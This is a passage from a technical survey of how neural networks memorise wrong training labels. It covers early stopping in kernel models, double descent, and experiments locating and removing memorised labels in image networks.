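With the kernel fixed, training fits separate components of the labels at different speeds. Each component belongs to an eigenvalue s of the matrix with entries x_i · x_j/d. Writing b for μ⋆²/μ₁² and measuring time t in suitable units, the component's weight in new predictions is

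F(s) = s/(s + b) · (1 − e^(−t(s+b))).

Components with a large s settle first, so stopping early mostly leaves out those with a small s. Whether this helps depends on how much noise the small-s components contain. The noise-to-signal ratio, b_c, is 0.939 in the example. Once training has finished, a component adds variance to new predictions in proportion to (s + b_c)/(s + b) per unit of agreement with the rule.

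At 2.22 examples per dimension, the positive values of s run from about 0.24 to 6.2, and the components with the smallest s settle last. For the ReLU kernel, b is 0.36, and the noise factor is 1.95 at the smallest s and 1.09 at the largest. The last components to settle are the noisiest, so it helps to stop before they do. For the Gaussian kernel with η = 3, b is 5.36, and the noise factor is 0.21 at the smallest s and 0.62 at the largest. Here the last components are the cleanest, so stopping early would lose useful signal.

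The general result has the same boundary as the one for the ridge penalty:

- Above the critical ratio, the rule error falls at first but eventually rises, so some finite stopping time is best.
- At or below the critical ratio, the rule error falls throughout training, and the best predictor is the one that fits every label.
- At the critical ratio, the end of training also has a lower rule error than any stopped or finished solution for any other kernel in the family.

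The last point holds because no choice of weights F(s) can do better than weights proportional to s/(s + b_c), and finished training gives weights of this form when b = b_c. Stopping early never gives this form, because the solution then contains the exponential factor. A ridge penalty keeps the form because it only adds λ/μ₁² to b. Above the critical ratio, a well-chosen penalty therefore does slightly better than the best stopping time.

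The boundary depends on the share of random labels, ε, but not on the amount of data or the size of the initial weights. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, it lies at ε = 0.263. Stopping early gains nothing below that share, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová find gains of a few tenths of a percentage point above it. Their simulations with the full Gaussian kernel, in 1,000 and 4,000 dimensions, match the predicted curves.

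Interpolation is best only when a kernel's ratio is below the critical ratio. The critical ratio is 1.32 when no labels are random and falls as label noise increases, so with noisier labels a kernel needs a larger private part for interpolation to be best. The ReLU kernel's ratio is 1.66, so in this model a readout on random ReLU features always benefits from a penalty or early stopping, even with clean labels.

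### How far the model reaches

These exact results depend on the squared error. With the hinge loss, which stops penalising a score once it is at least 1 on the correct side, Farné and colleagues had to find the best penalty numerically. With that penalty, the ReLU kernel reaches a rule error of 20.3% in the table's setting. This is lower than the rule error of any interpolating kernel they considered, for either loss, so learning the rule still conflicts to some extent with storing every exception.

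The inputs are also idealised. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová extended the boundary to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, provided that the rule's direction is unrelated to those directions. In a useful representation, one would expect the rule to lie mostly in the directions that vary most, and the boundary can then move. When Farné and colleagues used photographs instead of Gaussian inputs, the best Gaussian kernel for fitting every label had an η of about 6.75. With a tuned penalty, the best η was about 4, and the error was lower. The trade-off remained, but perfect memory and the best prediction no longer coincided exactly.

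Nor does the critical kernel learn the rule efficiently when data are plentiful. Let α be the number of examples per input dimension. In Bartlett and colleagues' terms, the model has d strong directions, so the fitted noise costs about d/n, or 1/α, in squared error. The rule error is the angle between the learned and true weight vectors divided by π, and this angle is proportional to the square root of the squared error. For large α, the rule error is therefore about

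(1/π) √( (1 − a²)/(a²α) ),

which is 0.31/√α at ε = 0.1. This leading term is the same for every kernel in the family and every fixed penalty, so with enough data, fitting all the noise adds almost nothing to the error.

The Bayes-optimal error, however, falls as 1/α, and is about 0.67/α at ε = 0.1. With 100 examples per dimension, it is 0.7%, compared with 3.1% for the kernels. Switching to the hinge loss does not appear to improve the kernels' rate. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could approach the optimal rate and still store every exception.

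## What networks do over time when some training labels are wrong

The exact results so far are for features that stay fixed while the readout trains. In an ordinary network the features change too, and nobody has a general formula for when the fitted noise starts to do harm. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put known errors into the training labels, count how many the network has fitted after each pass through the data (an *epoch*), and track the test error.

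### Random and partly random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The ability to fit random labels had little to do with test accuracy on the real task. A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units fitted all the random labels, though it reached only 52% test accuracy when trained on true ones. Networks fitted images of random pixels even sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label.

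Weight decay did not stop the Inception network from fitting random labels, though it did stop AlexNet, an older image network.

They also mixed true and random labels. With probability p, they replaced each image's label with a class drawn at random from all ten. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and their final test error rose steadily with p towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. The best possible predictor would not get worse in this way, because even at p = 0.9 an image has its true label with probability 0.19 and each wrong label with probability 0.09, so the true class is still the best guess. Some of the rise must come from having fewer informative labels and some from fitting the noise, but the final error alone cannot separate the two.

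### Shared patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. They found that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout, made networks fit noise less well without reducing their accuracy on real data.

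The earlier example of ten inputs and one wrong label shows why this order is natural. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps. On the first step, the nine clean examples push the signal weight one way and the flipped example pushes it the other way, for a net push of 8. Each private weight gets a push of 1 from its own example. At time t, in suitable units, the signal weight is

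b(t) = 0.727 · (1 − e^(−11t)),

and the flipped input's score, counted as positive when it favours the true class, is

0.8 · (1 − e^(−11t)) − 1.8 · (1 − e^(−t)).

The signal weight reaches 90% of its final value at t = 0.21. The readout continues to assign the flipped input to its true class until about t = 0.59, when it begins to output the wrong label. The late phase does no damage in this example because the signal weight never falls.

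Networks can learn the patterns that examples share even when wrong labels far outnumber right ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and obtained a test accuracy above 90%. A tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so the true digit gets about 11 labels in every 101 and each wrong digit gets about 10. That small surplus is enough if there are many examples. The result depends on the errors being spread evenly, because if one wrong digit got 12 labels in every 101, it would be the better guess based on the training labels.

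### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues used the term *double descent* for a curve in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit its training labels, and then falls again. The textbook curve is U-shaped, with no second fall. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found double descent in modern networks. In one set of runs, they trained ResNet-18 image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. Wrong labels made the peak more pronounced.

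The peak is easiest to understand in a linear readout. Take two training inputs with two features each, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and labels +1 and −1, one of which is an error. The only weights that fit are (1, −20). The second weight is large because a small difference between the inputs must produce a large difference in score. These weights give a new input (1, 1) a score of −19. Now add a third feature, equal to 1 for the second training input and 0 for the others. The minimum-norm solution becomes about (1, −0.2, −2), and the new input's score is 0.8. When there are exactly as many features as examples, only one set of weights fits the labels, but extra features can allow the readout to fit them with smaller weights.

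With n examples and p equal Gaussian features, fitted noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1) to the expected squared error, as before, if p is above n + 1. If p is below n − 1, it adds σ²p/(n − p − 1). With 1,000 examples this gives:

| Features | Fits every label? | Error from fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 0.11σ² |
| 500 | no | 1.0σ² |
| 900 | no | 9.1σ² |
| 990 | no | 110σ² |
| 1,010 | yes | 111σ² |
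| 1,100 | yes | 10σ² |
| 2,000 | yes | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | yes | 0.11σ² |

The table leaves out the error from any signal the readout fails to capture, and this error also depends on the number of features. A ridge penalty lowers the peak by preventing very large weights.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended this account from model size to training time. They measured a training procedure by the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and found that test error peaks where that number roughly equals the size of the training set. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a large network can pass through the peak as it trains, with its test error falling, rising and falling again. Adding data can also raise test error over some range of training set sizes, because a larger set may bring a network that was well past the peak back to it.

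### Double descent over epochs

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed this process for much longer than usual. They changed 30% of CIFAR-10's training labels to a wrong class and trained three fully connected networks, with about 14, 9 and 4 million weights. They trained the largest for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million. At intervals they recorded the loss separately on clean examples, mislabelled examples and test images.

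The largest network learned only the clean examples until about epoch 100. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. After that, its test loss fell again, even though it already fitted the wrong labels well and continued to fit them slightly better. The mid-sized network's test loss stopped improving but did not rise, and the smallest network's test loss rose and did not recover.

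By the end, all three networks had fitted clean and wrong labels about equally well, so fitting the noise well is not enough to produce the second descent. Kubo and colleagues describe the largest network's final state as benign overfitting, which seems too strong if the term means an excess risk near zero. They identify double descent from the test loss, which also depends on how confident the network is in its mistakes. That loss may fall from its peak and still be well above the best achievable loss.

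Researchers have explained double descent over time in several ways. According to Kubo and colleagues, theorists working on linear models have traced it to features being learned at different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz argued that each layer of a deep network can produce a U-shaped curve with its own timing, and that the sum of these curves has two descents. Neither explanation requires the network to change how it stores wrong labels, whereas Kubo and colleagues think such a change makes the second descent possible.

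### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Even without added noise, long training affects different datasets differently. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, until it had fitted all the labels, and its validation performance did not get worse. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90. Its validation loss rose as it fitted more of the training set, and the best model came from the middle of the run. Zhang and colleagues had already seen signs that, with other regularisers switched off, early stopping helps on ImageNet but not necessarily on CIFAR-10.

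Wen and colleagues call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop while the model fits more training data. This is easier to check than a limit as the amount of data grows, but it is a weaker property, because validation performance can stay poor throughout.

Their explanation combines label noise with a modest surplus of parameters. ImageNet has about a million training images and a ResNet has on the order of ten million parameters, or roughly 10 per image, compared with 200 per image on CIFAR-10. The audits described earlier also found far more wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set than in CIFAR-10's test set. To show that the combination can do harm, Wen and colleagues analysed a linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters, with p features, n examples and a fixed ratio r = p/n above 1. They proved three things:

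- With clean labels, the fully trained classifier's error vanishes as n grows.
- If a share ρ of the labels is flipped, its error on clean test labels stays above a positive constant, however large n becomes.
- With the same flipped labels, stopping early gives an error that vanishes.

The constant in the second result is at most 2.3%, and it shrinks exponentially as r/ρ increases. This fits well with the theorem of Karhadkar, George and colleagues for small networks, which bounds the error with k flipped labels in d dimensions by exp(−C·d/k). Setting d = rn and k = ρn gives exp(−C·r/ρ). In both settings, harm from the fitted noise persists if features and examples grow in proportion, but it shrinks quickly as features are added.

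Wen and colleagues then varied label noise and network width on CIFAR-10. When they flipped between 10% and 60% of the labels, the ResNet-18's validation accuracy rose and then dropped, more sharply with more noise. In a second set of runs, they kept the noise at 20% and quadrupled the width of another ResNet in steps. The best accuracy during training barely changed with width, but the final accuracy rose. Wider networks therefore lost less accuracy when trained to the end, though they did little better than a narrow network stopped at its best point.

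These runs are clearer evidence that label noise makes overfitting harmful than that the number of parameters per image does. The ResNet-18 still had about 200 parameters per image when 10% label noise made its overfitting harmful. Wen and colleagues say they do not know how a parameter count in the linear model translates to a network. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 runs also differ in number of classes, image size and network, so no single comparison between them can isolate the effect of label noise.

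### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

In 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová designed an experiment to compare how a network behaves throughout training with how it behaves at the end. Their training set had 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss. They measured the test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the *memorisation error*, the share of training automobiles whose random label the network fails to predict.

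The experiments used networks with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. One network had fixed random convolutional features and a trained readout. The others, with all layers trained, were a two-layer convolutional network, deeper ones with four and six layers, and two residual networks, whose shortcut connections let them be deeper still. These were trained for 1,500 epochs on the squared error with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The published curves average about 30 random seeds.

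In the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower trained networks, test error fell and then rose as memorisation error approached zero. In the larger, deeper networks, test error essentially did not rise. It was lowest after they had fitted every random label, so stopping training earlier would not have visibly improved it.

An obvious objection is that the noise sits on automobiles and the test uses only cats and dogs. A network that tells automobiles apart from animals could memorise the automobiles' labels without touching the part of its representation that the test depends on. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on 1,400 additional cats and dogs. This and their other controls came out as follows:

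| Change | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and mirrored images, falling learning rate, about 440 parameters per image | test error levels off with all random labels fitted |
| Optimiser | half the learning rate, larger batches, no momentum, or Adam | larger deep networks keep a smaller gap between final and best error |
| Amount of data (one residual network) | 1,536 to 9,216 images | final error close to the best |
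| Share of random labels (same network) | up to 80% | final error close to the best, at a level that varies |
| Random labels on cats and dogs, squared error | 10 seeds | larger deep networks still do best after fitting all of them, but some then worsen visibly |
| Random labels on cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 5 seeds | final error close to the best |

The effect survives the objection, though it is weaker under the squared error. The controls also show that the finding is limited, because a network can gain nothing from early stopping and still have a high test error. The level at which the error settled varied substantially across conditions, but this variation does not measure the harm done by fitting the noise, because more random labels in a training set of fixed size also means fewer correct ones to learn from.

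The fixed-feature readout took up to 10^12 steps of gradient descent, while the trainable networks took 82,500. At the end of training, the networks' outputs were on the correct side of the decision threshold for every random label, but their squared error was still positive because they did not match the labels exactly. Some of these networks might get worse with much longer training. But unequal training time cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-layer network did get worse, and it trained for the same 1,500 epochs as the deeper ones.

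These results are harder to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' noisy runs, where a deep ResNet with a similar surplus of parameters clearly lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% of its labels flipped. The amount of noise is about the same, because giving a fifth of the images random labels in a two-class task also makes about 10% of all labels wrong. But Wen and colleagues used ten classes, 50,000 images and weight decay, and nobody seems to have changed these one at a time to find out which matters.

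### Theories that favour early stopping

Two theoretical papers from 2025 follow networks that learn their own features, and both conclude that fitting the noise eventually does harm.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, studied a two-layer convolutional network on inputs made of two patches. One patch is a fixed signal vector, whose sign gives the true class, and the other is random noise specific to that input. They flipped a constant share of the training labels and proved that training has two stages. By the end of the first, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. If training stops there, the test error is at most exp(−d/(C·n)) for n examples with patches of dimension d, which is very small because they assume d is much larger than n. In the second stage, the training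 loss goes to zero, the network fits a constant share of the wrong labels, and the final test error is at least half the flip rate.

The first stage also justifies the common practice of finding wrong labels by their high loss. The logistic loss on an example is log 2, about 0.69, when its score is zero. At the end of the first stage, every clean example has a loss below this value and every mislabelled one has a loss above it.

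The bound on the final error depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each new input gets the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, plus some extra noise, instead of a fresh noise patch. Han and colleagues reuse patches to imitate irrelevant features that recur in real data, such as backgrounds. With a flip rate of 20%, the chosen example has the same true class as the new input half of the time, and in a fifth of those cases its label was flipped. The network then misclassifies the new input because it has memorised the wrong label, so the error is at least 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. In the ten-input example, this corresponds to a new input that shares the flipped input's private coordinate. If the noise patches were fresh and d much larger than n, they would be nearly perpendicular to all the stored ones, and the same memorised labels would probably do little harm.

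Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on the airplane and automobile images in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled examples fell, then rose to 100%, as the theory predicts. Its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels, but this comparison doesn't show whether stopping early would have helped.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, test on fresh inputs. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the target is a function of the input's projection onto a single hidden direction, plus noise. The network averages the outputs of m hidden units, each multiplied by a second-layer weight. The number of examples, n, grows with m and d so that the ratio n/(md) stays fixed. In the main illustration this ratio is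 0.3, or about three parameters per example.

If the second-layer weights start small, training has three periods:

1. For a time that does not depend on m, the network learns the hidden direction, and its training and test errors fall together.
2. Until a time of order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly level.
3. From then on, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. The network has, in effect, unlearned the hidden direction.

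The delay comes from the size of the weights. In a classical bound, the limit on how well such a network can fit pure noise grows with the average size of its second-layer weights divided by √m. The weights must therefore grow to order √m before the network can fit the noise, which takes gradient descent a time of order m. A network four times as wide takes about four times as long to start overfitting. Montanari and Urbani derived these results with a method from statistical physics and a Gaussian approximation, and simulations of real two-layer networks matched them closely.

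If the second-layer weights start large, the network instead quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target. It then fits noise through changes unrelated to the hidden direction, so it never learns the useful feature properly. The starting weights, as well as the network's size, therefore affect how soon it overfits and what it has learned by then.

### What could reconcile them

Depth is the simplest possible explanation for the disagreement. Both theories concern two-layer networks, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's two-layer network behaved as both predict. Their results are evidence against early stopping only for larger, deeper networks, which neither theory covers.

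The surplus of parameters also differs. Montanari and Urbani illustrate their result with about three parameters per example, while the networks that did not get worse in the CIFAR-10 experiment had many more. Wen and colleagues' runs with wider networks fit this pattern. The larger networks had already fitted every random label, so they were not still in the delay before overfitting that Montanari and Urbani describe. The delay could still affect what happens after the labels are fitted, since Montanari and Urbani's third period ends only when the training error reaches zero.

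The data may matter just as much. In the theories, all directions other than the signal are pure noise, but photographs of cats and dogs have a lot of shared structure. A deep network might use that structure to keep the memorised labels separate from the features it needs for new images.

The strength of the signal can determine how well a network generalises even when no training labels are wrong. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied a two-patch model much like the one above, but with a weaker signal, correct training labels and fresh noise in the test inputs. Ordinary gradient descent fitted the training set through the noise patches and ended with a test error of at least 24%. Randomly flipping a small share of the labels, with a new set of flips at every step, made the test error very small. The network can't memorise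 these changing flips as it could fixed wrong labels, and they also keep it from fitting the noise patches too closely while it continues to learn the signal.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that fixed features can also produce the pattern they saw in deep networks. In their kernel model, full interpolation is the best stopping point when the features have the right balance of shared and private parts. They leave open whether deep networks learn features with a similar balance, and how training would produce such features.

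## Which layers hold the memorised labels

Engineers often reuse a trained network by replacing its readout with a new one trained on the network's features. This removes memorised wrong labels if they are stored in the readout. But if the features have changed to fit those labels, the new readout may reproduce them even though it was never trained on them.

In image networks, the accuracy of the random-label heads described earlier rises with depth. But this accuracy measures how much a new readout could memorise, so we cannot use it to determine which layers hold the wrong labels from the network's own training.

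### Useful features from random labels

In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on entirely random labels. Each network had an encoder, such as a ResNet-18 without its final layer, and a readout called the projector. The projector had a hidden layer of 65,536 units. With a 512-number representation as input, that layer has about 34 million weights, roughly three times as many as the encoder.

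Anagnostidis and colleagues judged the encoder by *nearest-neighbour probing*. After training the network on random labels, they computed the representation of every training image and attached the image's true label. The probe then gives each test image the most common class among the 20 training images with the closest representations. It has no weights to train, so it succeeds only if the encoder already places images of the same class near each other. An untrained ResNet-18 does this to some extent. They therefore call memorisation benign only if the network fits all its random labels and the probe does better on the trained encoder than on the untrained one.

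The deciding factor was data augmentation, which replaces each image with a new variation every time the network trains on it. Here it cropped and mirrored the images, changed their colours, and blended pairs of images along with their labels. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the ResNet-18's final representation.

| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
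| None | 40.6% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% | 46.6% |

Without augmentation, training on random labels damaged the encoder as well as the projector, and the damage grew with depth. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the nearest-neighbour probe's accuracy from 36.9% to 34.3% at the output of the first of the encoder's four stages, and from 36.2% to 14.9% at the output of the last. The final representation kept some information about the true classes that this probe misses. A linear readout trained on it with true labels reached 29.8%, compared with 43.8% on an untrained encoder.

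With augmentation, the encoder stored almost none of the noise. Anagnostidis and colleagues probed each layer twice, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. Throughout the encoder, the random-label probe did no better than chance. In the projector, its accuracy rose sharply, while that of the true-label probe fell to chance. The encoder's features were also useful for classifying images from other datasets.

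### Why augmentation protects the features

A random label carries no information about an image, so the useful signal must come from the augmentation. Suppose an image has B augmented versions, all with the same random label y. Let f_a be the network's output for version a, and f̄ the average of these outputs. The squared error then splits into two parts:

(1/B) Σ |f_a − y|² = (1/B) Σ |f_a − f̄|² + |f̄ − y|².

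The first part, which does not involve the label, is small only if the network gives nearly the same output for every version of an image, whatever its cropping or colour. Methods that learn features without labels often train for this property directly. The second part contains the noise, because it pulls images of different classes towards the same output whenever they share a random label. With more possible labels, fewer images share one, and the probe's accuracy rose with the number of labels and was highest when every image had its own label.

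A network could memorise each version of an image separately instead of learning to ignore these differences. Anagnostidis and colleagues tested how far this can go by giving every version its own random label. With enough versions per image, the network could no longer fit these labels within 5,000 epochs. They conclude that augmentation produces more data than the network can memorise item by item, so the network has to use what the versions of an image have in common.

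Another control, which supports this account, replaced the augmented versions of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 different photographs of the same true class, and gave all 50 the same random label. The probe's accuracy was only 12.4%. The network can memorise these 50,000 photographs one by one, so it had no need to find what each group shared. Ordinary augmentation of 1,000 randomly labelled images gave 54.7%, well above the 36.8% from 1,000 images with true labels and no augmentation.

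The network made no visible progress for about 3,000 epochs before it began to fit the labels. Narrow projectors failed to learn within the available time, and wider ones generally gave better features. The experiment shows that the earlier layers need not memorise the noise, but this may not carry over to standard networks, which have much smaller readouts and are usually trained on mostly correct labels.

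### Resetting layers and removing neurons

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) studied this more usual case. Many researchers then believed that memorisation happened in the last few layers, partly because nearest-neighbour probes could recover the assigned labels of mislabelled images only there. Maini and colleagues tested this belief in several ways on two ResNets and a vision transformer, which they trained on small images with 10% of the labels wrong.

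Maini and colleagues first compared the gradients from clean and mislabelled examples. The mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as all the clean examples together, and no layer stood out. In every layer the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was memorising the wrong labels, which they take as a sign that the overfitting may not be benign. This seems to be weak evidence of harm, because once a shared weight has stopped changing, the gradients on it must cancel whether or not the memorised labels affect new predictions. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the gradients on the signal weight cancel while the readout is still fitting the flipped label through a private weight.

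Next, they *rewound* single layers, replacing a layer's final weights with those from an earlier epoch. The networks fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30. Rewinding the last layer had little effect, though it should have erased the memorised labels if that layer held them. The layers that mattered differed between networks, but were much the same for clean and mislabelled examples.

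The most informative test was retraining, in which Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial weights, froze all the others and trained the reset layer on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must therefore contain enough information to produce the wrong labels. If the wrong labels do not return, the test is inconclusive, because the layer may have held them or training may have found a different solution that fits the clean examples.

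Maini and colleagues then looked for the individual neurons that hold memorised labels. For 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images, they switched off the most influential channels of a ResNet-9 one at a time until the prediction changed. On average this took 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. The channels were scattered over many layers, in a similar pattern for both groups. They conclude that a few neurons, spread through the network, hold each memorised label.

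The low number could also mean that memorised predictions are fragile. In the ten-input example, the flipped input's score is the sum of 0.727 from the signal and −1.727 from its private weight. Removing that weight restores the true class, while removing a clean input's private weight leaves its class unchanged. A mislabelled image likewise has general features that favour its true class, so even a small disturbance may change the prediction.

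Training can also confine memorisation to chosen neurons. In *example-tied dropout*, some neurons in each layer are always active, while others are active only for particular training examples. Switching off the second group after training on CIFAR-10 reduced the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. This shows that training can separate memorisation from generalisation, but the two may not be separate in a network trained without this constraint.

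### How reliable the methods are

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested such methods where the correct layers were known. They trained 12-layer language models on two text classification tasks at once, and let the task with wrong labels change only two chosen layers. Retraining layers, or swapping them with those of a model trained on correct labels, identified the chosen layers almost perfectly. Ranking layers by their gradients put a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time, and so did a probe for telling clean examples from mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues' retraining test therefore deserves more weight than their gradient evidence. Dankers and Titov point out, however, that their check favours retraining and swapping, because it confines the noise to whole layers and these methods also change whole layers.

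They then trained the models normally on 12 tasks, each with 15% of its labels wrong. Changing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in detail, undoing it completely required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Together, the layers gradually moved a mislabelled example towards its assigned class, and deeper layers mattered more in tasks where the model generalised better.

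### Why both findings can hold

A gradual shift across layers explains part of the disagreement. If each layer moves an image a little closer to the wrong class, a nearest-neighbour probe may detect the wrong label only near the end, even though the label can depend on many earlier layers. Retraining instead tests whether the network can reproduce the label without what one layer has learned.

But the networks also differed. When Maini and colleagues retrained the last layer on clean examples, the network again predicted the wrong labels for the mislabelled images, so the features must already have grouped those images with the wrong class. In the networks that Anagnostidis and colleagues trained with augmentation, the features grouped images mostly by true class, so a new readout trained on true labels would recover the true class of most images.

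The training conditions can account for this difference. Strong augmentation made it hard for the encoder to identify individual images, and the large projector had ample capacity to memorise the random labels. When Anagnostidis and colleagues trained without augmentation, memorisation spread back into the encoder, which is closer to what Maini and colleagues found. Anagnostidis and colleagues also found that augmentation mattered more to feature quality as the share of random labels grew. However, they did not run the retraining test on their networks, so it is unclear how much each condition contributes to the difference.

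### Removing memorised labels from trained networks

More recent work on image models mostly supports the view that memorisation is spread out. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They then tried to delete the memorised labels by editing the weights, without further training.

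Their method writes a weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which connects one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. Each piece's score is the product of how strongly typical inputs vary along its input direction and how sensitive the loss is to changes along its output direction. The score approximates the *curvature* of the loss, or how sharply the average loss rises when that piece changes. A piece that many images use scores high, while one used for a single memorised image scores low because it hardly affects the average loss, even though it may be vital for that image. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pieces, up to 75% of the total score, and deleted the rest.

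Editing the first and last of the transformer's 12 blocks together worked best:

| Network | Wrong labels reproduced | Mislabelled images given their true class | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Pieces chosen by curvature | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Pieces chosen by size alone | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

After the curvature edit, the network classified the mislabelled training images almost as accurately as new ones. The wrong labels had evidently not destroyed the general features needed to recognise these images. The gain in validation accuracy suggests that the memorised labels had been lowering it, although Merullo and colleagues think the edit probably helped by acting as a regulariser. A network trained without added noise reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the noise.

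The edit to the first and last blocks succeeded, which is hard to explain if only the last layers stored the labels. This does not prove that those two blocks stored them, because any edit that breaks a necessary step can stop the network from producing the labels. Dankers and Titov cite a similar finding about facts in language models, where an edit's success was unrelated to whether a localisation method had identified the edited layer.

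*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from *unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of bad training data from a trained model. One existing method, Potion, looks for a small set of weights responsible for the bad data and weakens them. It works well when an attacker has added the same visual mark and the same wrong label to many images, but it fails on randomly mislabelled images. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that the network stores a shared pattern in a few places, whereas nothing causes unrelated wrong labels to be stored together. This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that memorisation depends on small numbers of neurons, if each wrong label depends on a different few.

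Example-tied dropout has the opposite weakness. It removes random errors but not the effect of the shared mark, which the network learns with the neurons that are always active. It would presumably also fail to remove systematic labelling errors, like those on the placeholder pages in RVL-CDIP.

### Refitting only the readout

Farné and colleagues tested directly whether replacing a trained network's readout can remove the memorised labels. Their 6,144 training images were a mix like Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's, with 4,916 correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,228 randomly labelled automobiles. They trained each network once, without augmentation or weight penalties. Then they removed the output layer, froze the features and computed the best linear readout for each of 257 ridge penalties, for no penalty, and in the limit of an infinite penalty. Because the features are fixed, each readout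 has an exact solution, so incomplete training of the readout cannot affect the comparison.

The main comparison was between a wide two-layer network and a four-layer network, each with about 2.7 million trainable parameters:

| Frozen features | Number of features | No penalty | Penalty with the lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, untrained | 14,204 | fits the random labels | forgets a substantial share of them |
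| Two-layer, trained | 14,204 | fits the random labels | forgets fewer, with a lower test error |
| Four-layer, untrained | 432 | cannot fit them all | cannot fit them all |
| Four-layer, trained | 432 | fits them all | still fits them all |

On untrained features, the ridge penalty improves predictions for new cats and dogs by preventing the readout from fitting some of the random labels. On the trained four-layer features, the readout that predicts best also reproduces every random label, so choosing the penalty by test error leaves all of them memorised.

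Training must have built information about the automobiles' labels into the features, because the readout has too few weights to fit those labels alone. By Cover's count, a readout with 432 weights and a constant can fit only about 866 random labels if the features are unrelated to them. On the trained features, it fits all 1,228 and also learns to tell cats from dogs. The same argument does not apply to the two-layer network, which has more features than training images, so its readout could store all the labels by itself.

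Farné and colleagues liken the trained four-layer features to the kernel with the critical ratio, for which fitting every label is also the best way to learn the rule. They do not claim that depth alone produces such features. The two-layer network also averages neighbouring pixels before its first layer, and the four-layer one normalises its activations. A deeper residual network showed the same tendency, as did runs in which the penalty applied to all the weights during training, though some of those runs stopped before they had converged.

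Putting all the random labels on automobiles may have made the noise easier to separate from the test classes, as in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment. In Merullo and colleagues' transformer, the mislabelled images came from the same classes as the test images, and the edit that removed the memorised labels also raised accuracy by almost five points. That edit changed the inner layers, which a penalty on the readout cannot do.

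## Training features that hide individual examples from the readout

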